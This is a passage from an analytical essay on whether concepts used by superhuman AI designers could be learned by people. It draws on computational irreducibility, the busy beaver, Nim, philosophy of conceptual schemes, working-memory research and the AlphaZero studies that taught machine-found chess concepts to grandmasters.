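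| State | If the cell holds 0 | If the cell holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, go right, switch to B | write 1, go left, switch to C |
| B | write 1, go right, switch to C | write 1, go right, stay in B |
| C | write 1, go right, switch to D | write 0, go left, switch to E |
| D | write 1, go left, switch to A | write 1, go left, stay in D |
| E | write 1 and halt | write 0, go left, switch to A |

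The machine starts in state A and halts after 47,176,870 steps. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, proved that no other five-state machine runs longer before halting. A person doing one step a second without sleep would need about a year and a half to finish.

An idea removes nearly all of the calculation that seems to be the whole obstacle here. Every so often the machine is in state A, reading a 0, with an unbroken run of x ones to its right and nothing else on the strip. Pascal Michel, who studied busy beavers in the 1990s, showed that what happens next depends on the remainder when x is divided by 3.

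- If the remainder is 0, the machine comes back to the same situation with (5x + 18)/3 ones.
- If the remainder is 1, it comes back with (5x + 22)/3 ones.
- If the remainder is 2, it halts.

Starting from 0, the run of ones grows to 6, 16, 34, 64, 114, 196, 334, 564, 946, 1,584, 2,646, 4,416, 7,366 and finally 12,284, which leaves a remainder of 2. Someone who knows the rule can do this with a pencil in a few minutes.

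The rule does not explain why the machine lasts for fourteen rounds. If the remainders were random, each round would have a one-in-three chance of being the last, and a machine would get this far about once in 300 tries. There are trillions of five-state machines, and this is the longest-running of those that halt, so its luck is unsurprising. But the only known way to see that it stops at 12,284 is to do the arithmetic.

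### Wolfram's claim that some computations have no shortcut

The physicist Stephen Wolfram thinks such leftovers are everywhere. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), he calls a process *computationally irreducible* if nobody can predict its outcome with much less effort than running it takes. Adding the whole numbers from 1 to n is reducible, because the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the sum directly.

Wolfram's best-known candidate for irreducibility is Rule 30, which repeatedly recolours a row of black and white cells. If a cell and its right neighbour are both white, the cell takes its left neighbour's colour. Otherwise, it takes the opposite of its left neighbour's colour. Starting from a single black cell, the rule produces a pattern whose middle column looks random.

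Mathematicians have proved part of the general claim. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no single method can tell, for every program, whether it will halt, and later theorems show that some problems have no fast solution. But these theorems rarely settle whether a particular program has a shortcut. In 2019 Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether finding the nth cell in Rule 30's middle column must take work that grows at least in proportion to n. Failed attempts to find a shortcut are weak evidence that none exists, since the five-state busy beaver also looks irreducible until someone thinks of dividing by 3.

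If Wolfram is right, a machine-made design could contain parts whose workings no one could explain more briefly than by running them. In a 2024 essay he compared machine learning to building a wall from whatever rough stones happen to fit, instead of from uniform bricks. A designer that searched through programs and kept the ones that passed its tests might build explicit code in the same way. Readers would not be missing a concept in that case, because no concept would explain these parts, and even the designer would understand them only by having run them.

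Irreducible parts would harm legibility less than one might expect, because irreducibility concerns exact outcomes, and people can often predict what they care about without them. For example, a cryptographic hash function scrambles data into a short fingerprint, and cryptographers design it so that nobody can predict the result without running the function. They can still explain what each part is for and predict that changing one input bit will flip about half the output bits. A designer would also have a reason to avoid irreducible parts where it needed to predict its successor's behavior, though it might use them freely where testing was enough.

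### When the missing piece is an idea

Nim shows how a missing concept can cause opacity when little length or calculation is involved. Two players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Anyone can build a table of won and lost positions by working backwards from the end of the game, as in chess. With three heaps, the positions lost for the player to move include (1, 2, 3), (1, 4, 5), (2, 4, 6) and (3, 5, 6). A person could read every entry for heaps of up to seven and still not know what to do with heaps of 50, 60 and 70. A faster reader could extend the table, but would have to extend it again for every larger heap.

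Charles Bouton published the missing idea in 1901. If the heap sizes are written in binary, one under another, the player to move is in a losing position exactly when every column contains an even number of 1s. For heaps of 1, 4 and 5, the rows are 001, 100 and 101, so the columns contain two, zero and two 1s. Anyone who knows this rule can play perfectly with heaps of any size, without the table.

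The argument about superhuman designers depends on cases like this one, in which the machine has an idea that no person has. Such cases are hard to recognise from outside. Someone looking at the Nim table before 1901 could not have known that a simple rule produces it, and nobody today can be sure that no simple rule explains the 549-move win in chess.

In these tests, finding a shorter version or a helpful idea shows what the reader was missing, but years of failing to find one don't show that none exists. Mathematicians have proved that no program can compute, for every text, the length of the shortest program that prints it, so there is no general way to confirm that a piece of code is as short as it can be.

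The causes also overlap, because a good concept usually makes a text shorter and a calculation quicker, so a missing concept can look like excess length or tedious work. The shortened Riemann proof is hard to interpret for this reason. Deleting unused code saved about 8 percent, while rewriting saved more than 99 percent. The rewrite may have removed clumsy repetition or introduced better concepts, and line counts alone can't show which. Stronger evidence would come from finding a concept inside the machine, teaching it to people and seeing whether they do better on new cases.

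## What it means for a concept to be beyond humans

Some concepts are beyond people only until someone explains them, like the binary rule for Nim, which nobody had until a paper supplied it in 1901. Others are out of reach however they are explained, as the concept of an electron is for monkeys. People who worry about alien concepts in machine-made code often go from claiming the first kind of gap to claiming the second without noticing. The grades below sort concepts by what a person would have to do to acquire them.

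- (a) The machine combines or weights familiar concepts in a new way. Alpöge's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture turned out to be like this.
- (b) The machine has a new concept, and people can learn it. A machine that played Nim by Bouton's rule in 1900 would have been an example.
- (c) People could learn the concept, but only at a prohibitive cost.
- (d) No person could learn the concept, even with good teaching and ample time.

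Grades (b) to (d) are superhuman concepts, and only (d) is unlearnable. The border between (a) and (b) is imprecise, because a new arrangement of old ideas becomes a concept of its own once people can reuse it on other problems. The border between (b) and (c) depends on what the knowledge is for and who is paying for it.

Whether a concept is beyond humans also depends on whether there is a teacher. Alfred Harwood's *Abstractions are not Natural* mentions the dance a honeybee uses to show other bees where the flowers are. People needed years of study to work it out, but a child can now learn the idea in one lesson. If an AI designer can't or won't explain its concepts well, readers will have to work them out themselves, which may take far more effort than being taught.

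The fourth premise of the argument against readable code is that people cannot acquire the essential concepts with an acceptable amount of time and effort. This requires (c) or (d), but the usual examples establish neither. In *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, Del Rivo imagines a modern physicist who arrives in the year 500 with some electronics and struggles to explain how they work. But physics students learn the same material in a few years, so the example belongs in (b).

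Del Rivo also gives three general reasons to expect alien concepts. There may be many ways of dividing up the world, some abstractions may be more useful than ours, and the underlying truth may look nothing like our picture of it. These are decent reasons to think that a strong AI system will have concepts people lack, but not to think that people couldn't learn them.

### Lacking a sense and lacking a concept

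Harwood describes two systems that explore the same world with the same goals. One sees through a colour camera and the other through a black-and-white camera that is otherwise identical. The first forms a concept of blue and the second doesn't. Harwood uses the example to challenge the natural abstraction hypothesis, but it also shows that a system can lack a concept because it isn't getting the data, regardless of its intelligence.

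Suppose the second system gets coloured filters to put in front of its lens. It can then find that certain surfaces look dark through a red filter and bright through a blue one. It would have a usable concept of blue while still seeing only shades of grey. Astronomers do much the same when they build colour pictures from sensors that record only brightness. A reply to Harwood's post makes a similar point about people, who cannot see infrared or radio waves but developed useful concepts of both as their abilities grew.

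A reader of code can usually ignore whether the system would know what blue looks like. A machine that works from thousands of sensor readings may therefore seem more alien than it is, and people reading its code may need an instrument more than greater intelligence.

### Davidson's case against untranslatable minds

In the most extreme version of (d), a mind has no concepts that we can grasp. Davidson (1974) argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* that this idea makes no sense. His argument goes roughly as follows.

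1. If two groups have different conceptual schemes, neither can translate the other's language.
2. To say that something is a language nobody here can translate, we need some other reason to call it a language. The usual reason is that it organises the world (or experience), or that it fits the world.
3. Organising requires separate things to organise. A person can arrange the shoes and shirts in a closet, but an instruction to organise the closet itself and leave its contents alone would be baffling. So anyone who can say what the alien language organises has already found things that both languages pick out, and has begun to translate.
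4. A theory that fits all possible evidence is simply true. An alien scheme would therefore be one that is largely true but untranslatable.
5. We have no understanding of truth in a language apart from translation. Davidson relies here on the logician Alfred Tarski, whose test for a theory of truth demands statements such as "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white". For a foreign sentence, the second half has to be a translation.

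Davidson concludes that nothing could count as a wholly untranslatable scheme. The fifth step of his argument is the most doubtful. Tarski's test shows what we need in order to state when a foreign sentence is true, but the sentence might be true even if none of us can state when it is.

Even if Davidson's argument works, it offers little reassurance to someone reading a strange program. He accepts that one language may contain terms that match nothing in another, and he thinks we can make sense of these gaps if they are local and translation otherwise succeeds. A superhuman concept in a program would be a local gap, since the reader and the machine share the programming language, the task and usually the test of success.

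He also doubts that there is always a fact about whether two speakers differ in their concepts or only in their beliefs. Ketches and yawls are both two-masted sailing boats, but they differ in where the rear mast stands. If a friend with good eyesight points at a ketch and calls it a yawl, they are probably using the word differently rather than misjudging the mast's position. Readers of machine-made code would face the same choice between interpretations whenever a variable called `risk` took a high value in a case that looked safe to them.

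Davidson also considers a chain of translators. English speakers can translate Saturnian, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. People might end up in this position with AI if each system could explain only its immediate successor. Davidson asks how we would know that the Saturnian was translating and not doing something else. He means this question to undermine the example, but for engineers it is a practical problem. They can partly answer it by asking the Saturnian what the Plutonian will do next and checking whether the prediction is right.

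### Nagel's nine-year-olds and Edward's chess player

Thomas Nagel replied to Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He observes that people with a permanent mental age of nine cannot conceive of some truths, which hold anyway. There might also be beings as far above us as we are above these people, so there may be truths that we can't conceive of. Nagel adds that if only such people existed, one of them could still correctly suspect that some truths lay beyond them all.

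His example is not a clear case of (d). A questioner on AskPhilosophers discussed a version in which the nine-year-olds cannot understand Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electricity and magnetism. The questioner suggested that real nine-year-olds are very smart and lack only time and information. If someone who kept a nine-year-old's brain forever could understand the equations after 60 years of learning, the equations are (c) for them, not (d).

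The comparison also ranks minds on a single scale, with the child below the adult and the adult below the superior being. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue against ranking minds this way. They expect AI systems to combine superhuman abilities with failures that few people would make, sometimes within a single field. Their argument doesn't undermine Nagel's conclusion, which requires only one truth that another mind can grasp and we cannot. But it implies that a system could be far ahead of people on most tasks without being to them what an adult is to a child.

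Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, complains that Nagel explains why his conclusion is natural without answering Davidson's argument about truth. Edward then gives his own example, in which a child who knows the rules of chess watches a game and asks why one player resigned. The players explain, using the board, that the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves, but the child can't follow. Tests show that the child can follow such explanations only in simple positions and will never manage harder ones.

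The child already has every concept in the explanation, including king, move and checkmate. So a truth can be beyond someone who has all the concepts needed to express it. Edward points out that Davidson could accept this. Every truth that superior beings state might be translatable into English, and English speakers might still fail to understand some of the translations.

However strange its author, a program is written in a language that people know, so in Davidson's sense it is already translated before anyone reads it. Even so, the reader may be no better off than the child in Edward's example. That example is also a case of (a), because the child has the necessary concepts but struggles with how much there is to keep track of, which is again the problem of calculation.

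### McGinn's closed questions and Dennett's objection

The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks that (d) is real and that people have already encountered it. He calls a mind *cognitively closed* to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot enable it to grasp that property or theory. Minds are products of biology, with particular strengths and blind spots. Monkeys can grasp things that rats can't, and people can grasp things that monkeys can't, but it would be odd if human minds had no blind spots at all.

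McGinn's main example is consciousness. He assumes that some natural property of the brain produces it, and he sees two ways people might identify that property. They can look inward, which shows them consciousness but not the brain, or they can study the brain from outside, which shows them only tissue. He concludes that neither method reveals the link between the brain and consciousness.

One objection to McGinn is that people learned about electrons by theorising, without seeing or feeling one. He replies that theories built on physical observations will only lead to more physical concepts. He may be right about consciousness, which is an unusual subject, but his argument gives no reason to expect closure in chess, algorithms or engineering.

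Diana Pérez examines another part of McGinn's case. He starts from Noam Chomsky's distinction between problems, which the human mind is equipped to solve, and mysteries, which it is not. He supports the claim that philosophy consists of mysteries by describing the mind as a set of specialised modules. Pérez finds this inconclusive. Specialised equipment can have some new uses, since people do number theory even though nobody thinks evolution prepared them for it.

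*Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) separates two possibilities that McGinn's discussion treats as one. People may be unable to represent an answer at all, or they may have the answer but never find it satisfying. Quantum mechanics is arguably an example of the second, since physicists use it with great success and many still find it baffling. Such bafflement would not make a design illegible, because an engineer who can explain the parts and predict the effect of a change doesn't also need the design to feel natural.

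Daniel Dennett objects that the monkey is a poor precedent for a creature that can pose a question but never grasp the answer. A monkey doesn't understand the answers to questions about electrons, but it doesn't understand the questions either, and it isn't puzzled by them. People do understand the questions that McGinn says are closed to them.

This is a good reply to the argument from monkeys, but it fails as a general principle, because Edward's child understands what "Why did she resign?" means. Readers of a machine's code will nearly always be in the child's position, since anyone can ask why a piece of code works.

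### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view from McGinn. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he argues that people can understand anything that can be understood. His case has roughly four steps.

1. Any general-purpose computer can run any program that another computer can run, if it has enough time and memory.
2. Brains are computers in this sense, so a better brain could beat a human one only in speed, memory or the programs it runs.
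3. People can make up for a lack of speed and memory with pencil and paper, and now with machines.
4. People can also create new explanations without limit. To claim that some things have explanations that only other minds could grasp is, for Deutsch, another way of claiming that the world is inexplicable.

The first step is more or less a theorem, and the second is an assumption that many scientists share. But together they show only that a person could *run* whatever program a superior mind runs. Someone could do all the arithmetic of a trained neural network by hand and have no idea why its answers were right. If one answer took a trillion steps, working it out at a step per second would take about 32,000 years. Deutsch distinguishes running a program from understanding it, which is why he needs the fourth step. No theorem about computers supports that step, which is a bet that explanations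 never come in a form that human thought can't take in.

In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022), the physicist David Wolpert calls language perhaps the most important aid to thinking that people have developed, but also "horribly limited". If he is right, pen and paper let people write more sentences, but only of the kinds they could already write.

Even if Deutsch is right, people may not live long enough to meet his condition, "given time". At one new concept a minute, the rate that Segerie and Gédéon assumed, a person would still need about two thousand years to reach an idea that rested on a billion others. A large team could divide the work, but then each member would understand only a part, and perhaps nobody would understand how the parts fit together.

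If Deutsch's argument succeeds, it rules out (d) but not (c). The fourth premise needs only (c), so someone can accept all of *The Beginning of Infinity* and still think that a superhuman designer's code will be unreadable in practice.

### How many variables people can handle

The other half of Deutsch's condition is memory, which psychologists have measured. *How many variables can humans process?* (Halford, Baker and colleagues, 2005) tested how many variables people can relate at once. It used statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on others. If people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and the preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate, that is a two-way interaction. If the size of that difference depends on whether the cakes have icing, it is a three-way interaction, and so on.

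The participants were 30 academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all used to reading such data. They saw bar graphs of made-up results on everyday topics, along with incomplete descriptions, and had to choose the wording that made each description match its graph. Every variable had two values. To separate the effect of complexity from that of the amount of material, the team compared one harder problem with a pair of easier ones that together had about as much text and as many bars.

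Participants' accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions. A typical comment on the four-way problems was "Everything fell apart and I had to go back" (University of Queensland, *How much information is too much information?*, 2005). Participants did no better than chance on five-way interactions. Halford and colleagues concluded that four variables is about the limit.

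In the same press release, Halford said that if the world had five dimensions, people would not be able to understand it. The experiment doesn't support that strong a claim. His team chose these problems because they are hard to break into smaller ones, and most problems are easier to break up. Mathematicians work in five dimensions all the time, as Gao did when he extended the Jacobian counterexample. Algebra lets them deal with a few quantities at a time, so they don't have to picture five axes.

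The exact limit is also in dispute. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* describes an exchange between the psychologists Nelson Cowan and Juan Pascual-Leone. Pascual-Leone argued that Cowan's figure of about four might be too low, because it left out the effort of using procedures, and that the true figure was probably nearer seven. Cowan thought seven might be too high, because people in the relevant experiments had time to rehearse and group the material.

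Grouping matters more here than the number. *What Do Transitive Inference and Class Inclusion Have in Common?* describes two ways to stay within the limit. *Segmenting* means working in stages and keeping the intermediate results. *Chunking* means giving a group of things one label, as people do when they say "water" without thinking about two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom.

Chess masters remember positions from real games far better than novices do, but they are hardly better with pieces placed at random. *Chunking in working memory via content-free labels* explains that masters hold no more chunks than novices, but can fit several pieces into each one. In experiments described in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, people who could not rehearse recalled about three chunks, whether each chunk was a single word or a familiar pair of words. So the limit stays at three or four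 chunks, but learning changes how much each chunk can hold, and learning a new concept is one way to fit more into it.

### A rule with eight variables

People can follow some rules that depend on eight variables at once, although Halford's figures imply that they shouldn't be able to. Suppose a stairwell has eight floors, with a switch on each that can be up or down, and flipping any switch changes whether the lamp is on. If you know the positions of only seven switches, you still know nothing about the lamp. Statistically this is an eight-way interaction, and nobody could make sense of a graph of it. People use such lamps without difficulty because the lamp depends on whether the number of switches in the up position is odd or even, and anyone can work that out one switch at a time.

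Now suppose someone tosses a coin for each of the 256 possible switch settings to decide whether the lamp will be on. A person with the full list can look up any setting, and there is nothing else to understand. Fewer than one in 500 such lists has a description at least ten binary digits shorter than the 256-digit list itself. A concept has to be compact, so a typical list contains no concept that a machine could have but people lack.

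The hard case is between these two. A machine might use a compact rule in which eight on-off variables matter together and the intermediate results mean nothing to a human reader. The reader can still apply the rule with pen and paper, because any rule about eight on-off variables takes at most eight questions, asked one at a time. The reader can also predict the effect of a change by working through the rule again with one variable switched. So the rule does not belong in (d) as far as using it goes, though the reader still might not be able to say why it works.

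Good notation can do more. In binary, the Nim heaps of 50, 60 and 70 have 21 digits in total, counting leading zeros, and no one could consider 21 digits at once. In Bouton's layout, a player only has to check seven columns of three digits, which reduces the problem to an easy case of (b). But it took Bouton's idea to show that binary was the right notation, and having paper alone would not have led anyone to it.

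Even chunking might not be enough for some rules. It hides the relations inside each chunk, so it helps less when the reader needs those relations and the ones outside at the same time. The reader would have to keep opening and closing chunks. Nobody knows whether any really useful concept is like that. If one is, pen and paper would move it from (d) to (c), but the reader would need time to work through it at every use, whereas the machine processes all the variables together.

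A reader who can find no pattern in a rule has to go through its cases one by one to check that it always does what it should. Each extra two-valued variable doubles the number of cases. At one case per second, a rule with eight variables takes a few minutes to check, while a rule with thirty has more than a billion cases and takes 34 years.

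## Extracting AlphaZero's chess concepts and teaching them to grandmasters

Experiments can help show whether people can learn a machine's concepts, and the most direct one so far used the chess program AlphaZero. Chess is convenient for this because the best programs are much stronger than any person, and because people have been writing down what they know about the game for centuries, which makes new ideas easier to recognise.

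### How AlphaZero learned chess

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes AlphaZero, which starts with only the rules of chess and is given no human games or piece values. It combines a neural network with a tree search. The network takes a position and returns a probability for each possible move, along with an estimate of how the game will end. The search then tries out continuations, concentrating on moves that the network rates highly.

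The network and the search improve each other through self-play. AlphaZero plays against itself, using the search to choose its moves. Training then adjusts the network so that its move probabilities get closer to the search's choices and its estimates get closer to the games' actual results. The improved network makes the next searches better, and the cycle repeats.

After four hours of this, on thousands of specialised chips, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program. The fully trained version played Stockfish a hundred times, winning 28 games and drawing 72. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so its advantage came from better judgement about which positions to examine and how good they were. If AlphaZero has any concepts that people lack, that judgement is a likely place to find them.

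### Human concepts in a network that never saw a human game

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for familiar ideas first. They defined a concept loosely, as any function that assigns a number to a chess position. A simple one gives 1 if the player to move still has both bishops and 0 otherwise. More complicated ones, such as king safety, came from the formula that an older version of Stockfish used to judge positions. The team also wrote 116 concepts of their own.

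Each main layer of AlphaZero's network turns a position into 16,384 intermediate numbers, called activations. A *linear probe* multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and sums the results. McGrath and colleagues chose the weights to make the sum match a given concept as closely as possible on up to 100,000 positions from human games, then tested the probe on 30,000 new positions. To rule out the possibility that a probe succeeded merely because the concept was easy to work out from the board, they also ran probes on the raw board description and on an untrained network.

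The team found many human concepts in AlphaZero's network. Most were hard to detect for the first 32,000 of the million training steps and then quickly became easier. They also fitted a simple formula that predicts the network's estimate of the result from the number of pieces on each side. The formula's values for knights, bishops, rooks and queens settled close to those in beginners' books. Early in training, the network's estimate depended mostly on who had more pieces, and king safety and mobility became important later.

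The overlap with human concepts was incomplete. As AlphaZero improved, the probes' match with Stockfish's measure of threats got better, then worse. Most of the patterns the team found in the later layers without using human labels remained unexplained. Separately trained copies of AlphaZero also differed. In one well-known opening, two copies gave about 90 percent of their probability to one reply, and two others gave nearly as much to another that many experts consider equally good.

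A probe can also find information that the network does not use. McGrath and colleagues acknowledged in a 2021 preprint that their method measures correlation and cannot establish causes. Still, the network clearly arrived at many human ideas without seeing human play. It was harder to determine whether AlphaZero also had useful ideas that people did not.

### Searching for M − H

Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero for M − H, the knowledge that only the machine has. They published a preprint in 2023 and a revised version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, in a journal in 2025. They use M − H to cover both ideas that people lack and new ways of reasoning with ideas people already have, but not raw computing power. M − H is wider than the set of superhuman concepts because it includes familiar concepts in new combinations.

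The researchers began with 1,308 games that AlphaZero played against itself. From these they kept 3,974 positions in which the finished network and a slightly weaker version from earlier in training chose different moves. The finished network was rated 75 points higher on the Elo scale, which chess players use to measure strength, so it would be expected to score about 61 percent against the earlier version. The differences in their moves probably reflect something the finished network learned late in training, when it was already very good.

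For each position, the team compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines that it rejected. They assumed that some concept favoured the chosen line and that it corresponded to a direction in the network's activations. A direction here is a list of weights, *v*, with one weight for each activation. If *z* stands for the activations in a position, the weighted sum *v · z* measures how strongly the concept is present. They then solved this problem:

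minimise ‖*v*‖₁, subject to *v · z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v · z*⁻ₜ at every step *t*

Here *z*⁺ₜ is the list of activations after *t* moves of the chosen line, and *z*⁻ₜ is the same for a rejected line. The constraint requires the concept to score at least as high at every step of the chosen line as at the same step of the rejected one. Minimising the *L1 norm*, the sum of the weights' absolute values, pushes most of the weights to zero, which suits the idea that a concept is compact. For plans that avoid something instead of increasing it, the team reversed the inequality.

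Suppose a layer had only three activations, and they were (2, 5, 1) after the chosen move and (2, 1, 3) after the rejected one. The direction (0, 1, 0) gives the chosen move a score of 5 and the rejected move a score of 1, and it needs only one activation to do so. (A list of zeros would satisfy the formula as printed with an even smaller norm, so the software presumably also required some minimum difference.)

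The real layers have thousands of activations, and a single position supplies at most a few dozen comparisons, so some direction will nearly always fit, whether or not it means anything. Schut and colleagues checked the method on concepts that people already have. The directions they found satisfied 92 percent of the comparisons in held-out positions for a set of standard strategic themes, and 76 percent for Stockfish's concepts. Adding a little of a theme's direction to the network's activations could also make it better at puzzles on that theme. This is better evidence than a probe gives, because it shows that the direction can affect the network's moves.

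### Filtering the candidates

Two filters removed directions that were useless or already familiar. The first tested whether another AI system could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, the latest to agree with the finished network on the best move in fewer than 20 percent of the positions illustrating the concept. The team trained the student to imitate the finished network on some of these positions and tested it on the others. For comparison, they trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

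Students that practised on the concept's own positions learned much faster. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, they reached a level that had taken AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play training. This filter removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. Schut and colleagues report that figure together with their rule for choosing a student, so many of the rejected candidates may have been things earlier versions already knew rather than things a student failed to learn.

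The second filter tested whether a concept was new to people. Nobody can list everything that grandmasters know, so the team used their games as a substitute. They ran 17,184 positions from grandmaster games and 17,184 from AlphaZero's own games through AlphaZero's network, then compared the *rank* of the two sets of activations. The rank is the number of independent directions in which the activations vary, and the team treated it informally as a rough indicator of how many concepts a set of games contains.

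At layer 19, the last layer before the network splits into separate parts for choosing moves and estimating results, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. At layer 23, in the part that chooses moves, the ranks were closer, at 6,771 and 6,544. The raw board descriptions had almost the same rank, 728 for AlphaZero's games and 730 for the human games, so AlphaZero's positions were not more varied to begin with.

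This comparison is suggestive at best. Rank counts a weak direction as much as an important one. Both sets of activations come from AlphaZero's network, so they show how AlphaZero processes positions from human games, not what the players were thinking. A grandmaster might also know an idea well but rarely get the chance to use it.

To score a single concept, the team tried to rebuild its list of weights from the main directions in each set of games:

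novelty = (error using *k* directions from human games) − (error using *k* directions from AlphaZero's games)

If the activations from human games varied only along the floor of a room, while those from AlphaZero's games also varied in height, a concept pointing at the ceiling would be easy to rebuild from AlphaZero's directions but impossible to rebuild from the human ones, so its novelty score would be high. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its score was positive for every value of *k* they tried, which removed 27.1 percent of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Out of every thousand candidates, about 24 survived the first filter and 17 or 18 survived both.

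The novelty test is fairly lenient. It requires only a positive score, so a concept could pass by being slightly more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. The candidates also came from AlphaZero's games, which may have biased the comparison in their favour.

### Four grandmasters and about fifty puzzles

The team then tried to teach some of the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, all of whom have held world titles of some kind. In the preprint, the team thanks Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave by name for taking part, but the published scores are anonymous. Each grandmaster worked at home on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase.

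1. In the first phase they had two hours to choose a move in each position and write down their reasoning.
2. In the second they spent an hour studying the same positions together with AlphaZero's preferred line and a few alternatives. Nobody told them what the concepts were or gave them an explanation in words.
3. In the third they had two hours for new puzzles on the same concepts.

An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the written reasoning was wrong. All four did better in the third phase.

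| Grandmaster | First phase | Third phase | Extra puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | 1 |

The preprint gives the last player's final score as 44 percent, which would be 7 out of 16. Together, the four players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it. The large percentage gains come from only eleven more solved puzzles, nearly half of them from one player.

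Across the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The journal version reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because eight rises and two falls with a net gain of eleven puzzles imply a value of at least about 0.3. A cruder test counts only the direction of each change. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be rises about one time in eighteen. The improvement is therefore probably real, but not certain.

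### A concept that one player seems to have learned

Schut and colleagues describe one of the more successful concepts as a mixture of improving one's own pieces, restricting the opponent's and exploiting small weaknesses. The grandmaster who studied it solved none of the four puzzles in the first phase and two of the four in the third.

In one practice puzzle, White had a bishop to bring into play. The grandmaster moved it to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, inviting Black to attack it by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6, and then retreated it to e3. This led to the position the grandmaster wanted, except that Black's pawn was on h6 instead of h7.

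That square can decide the game, because in one continuation White gives up the queen, the most valuable piece, for a bishop and a knight. If the pawn is on h6, the black king is vulnerable and White stands better, but if the pawn is still on h7, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster called AlphaZero's move "clever" after seeing the analysis. In another practice puzzle, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move and later pushes a pawn in front of its own king, although players usually leave those pawns unmoved to protect the king.

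In the third phase, the grandmaster found two of AlphaZero's moves, both by a bishop, in new positions. One tied a black rook to the defence of a pawn before White began to play on the other side of the board. The other stopped White from advancing a pawn and made Black's pieces more active. Neither move appeared in the practice puzzles, so the player could not have copied it.

It is hard to say exactly what the player learned, and Schut and colleagues admit that the common element in their examples is not obvious. They tried to identify the concept by linking it to familiar ones that tend to occur in the same positions, and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces. But their full map contains 29 percent of all possible links between concepts, so an average concept has incoming links from more than two hundred others. A few of the strongest links only hint at the concept's meaning.

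A grandmaster can use an idea without being able to state it, as people do with grammar. That kind of knowledge would not be enough to make a machine-made design legible to a reviewer.

### A concept that did not get across

Another concept involved playing for space while a pawn behind. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a first-phase puzzle on this concept, then missed it in a third-phase one. Even the first answer was only partly right, because the player saw that White should advance on the king's side but missed the queen move that supported the advance and didn't realise how slowly White could proceed.

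In the later puzzle, AlphaZero pushes a pawn on the far left of the board. The grandmaster considered this move but rejected it because Black could bring a rook to a square where it seemed to protect the extra pawn. AlphaZero evaluates the rook as badly placed there and keeps pushing its own pawn to damage Black's position. Schut and colleagues conclude that the player probably did not learn the concept, and suggest that it may be inherently difficult or need more examples.

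The grandmaster understood every part of this plan. Space, pawns and misplaced rooks are ordinary chess vocabulary, and the disagreement was about how much each mattered. Schut and colleagues think this is typical. In their view, AlphaZero gives less weight than people do to the nominal value of pieces and more to space and activity, and it is quicker to switch from one side of the board to the other. On this account, many of its concepts are familiar ideas that it weighs differently than people do, so they belong in grade (a) and are not superhuman concepts.

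Some of the differences may come from different aims. AlphaZero doesn't get tired and has no reason to finish a game quickly. In one position, a grandmaster chose an exciting sacrifice that leads only to a draw, while AlphaZero made a small pawn move and kept a long-term advantage. The grandmaster then called the sacrifice "too emotional". A player can learn that lesson without acquiring a new concept.

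### Other explanations for the improvement

The biggest weakness of the human study is that it had no control group, whereas the team's tests on neural networks compared lessons on a particular concept with lessons on random positions. The grandmasters might have improved just as much after an hour with any set of AlphaZero's solutions, by learning to expect quiet, counterintuitive moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but argue that players at this level are less susceptible to this effect because they look for hidden ideas all the time. That is plausible but untested. Kramnik, at least, already knew AlphaZero's style, since he had analysed its games as a member of McGrath's team.

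Differences in puzzle difficulty are less of a worry. The team randomly assigned puzzles to the first and third phases, so harder puzzles were no more likely to come first. But with only four puzzles per concept, chance could still make a large difference to any one score.

Another problem is that the study scored answers against AlphaZero's own choice of move. In one position, AlphaZero plays a pawn move that forces an immediate draw. The grandmaster objected that many other moves also draw without risk and give a human opponent the chance to go wrong, which made AlphaZero's move the worst of them in a practical game. A player who learned to choose it would have got better at predicting AlphaZero but not at chess. The scoring could also miss real learning, because in the third phase grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another, which counted as a mistake.

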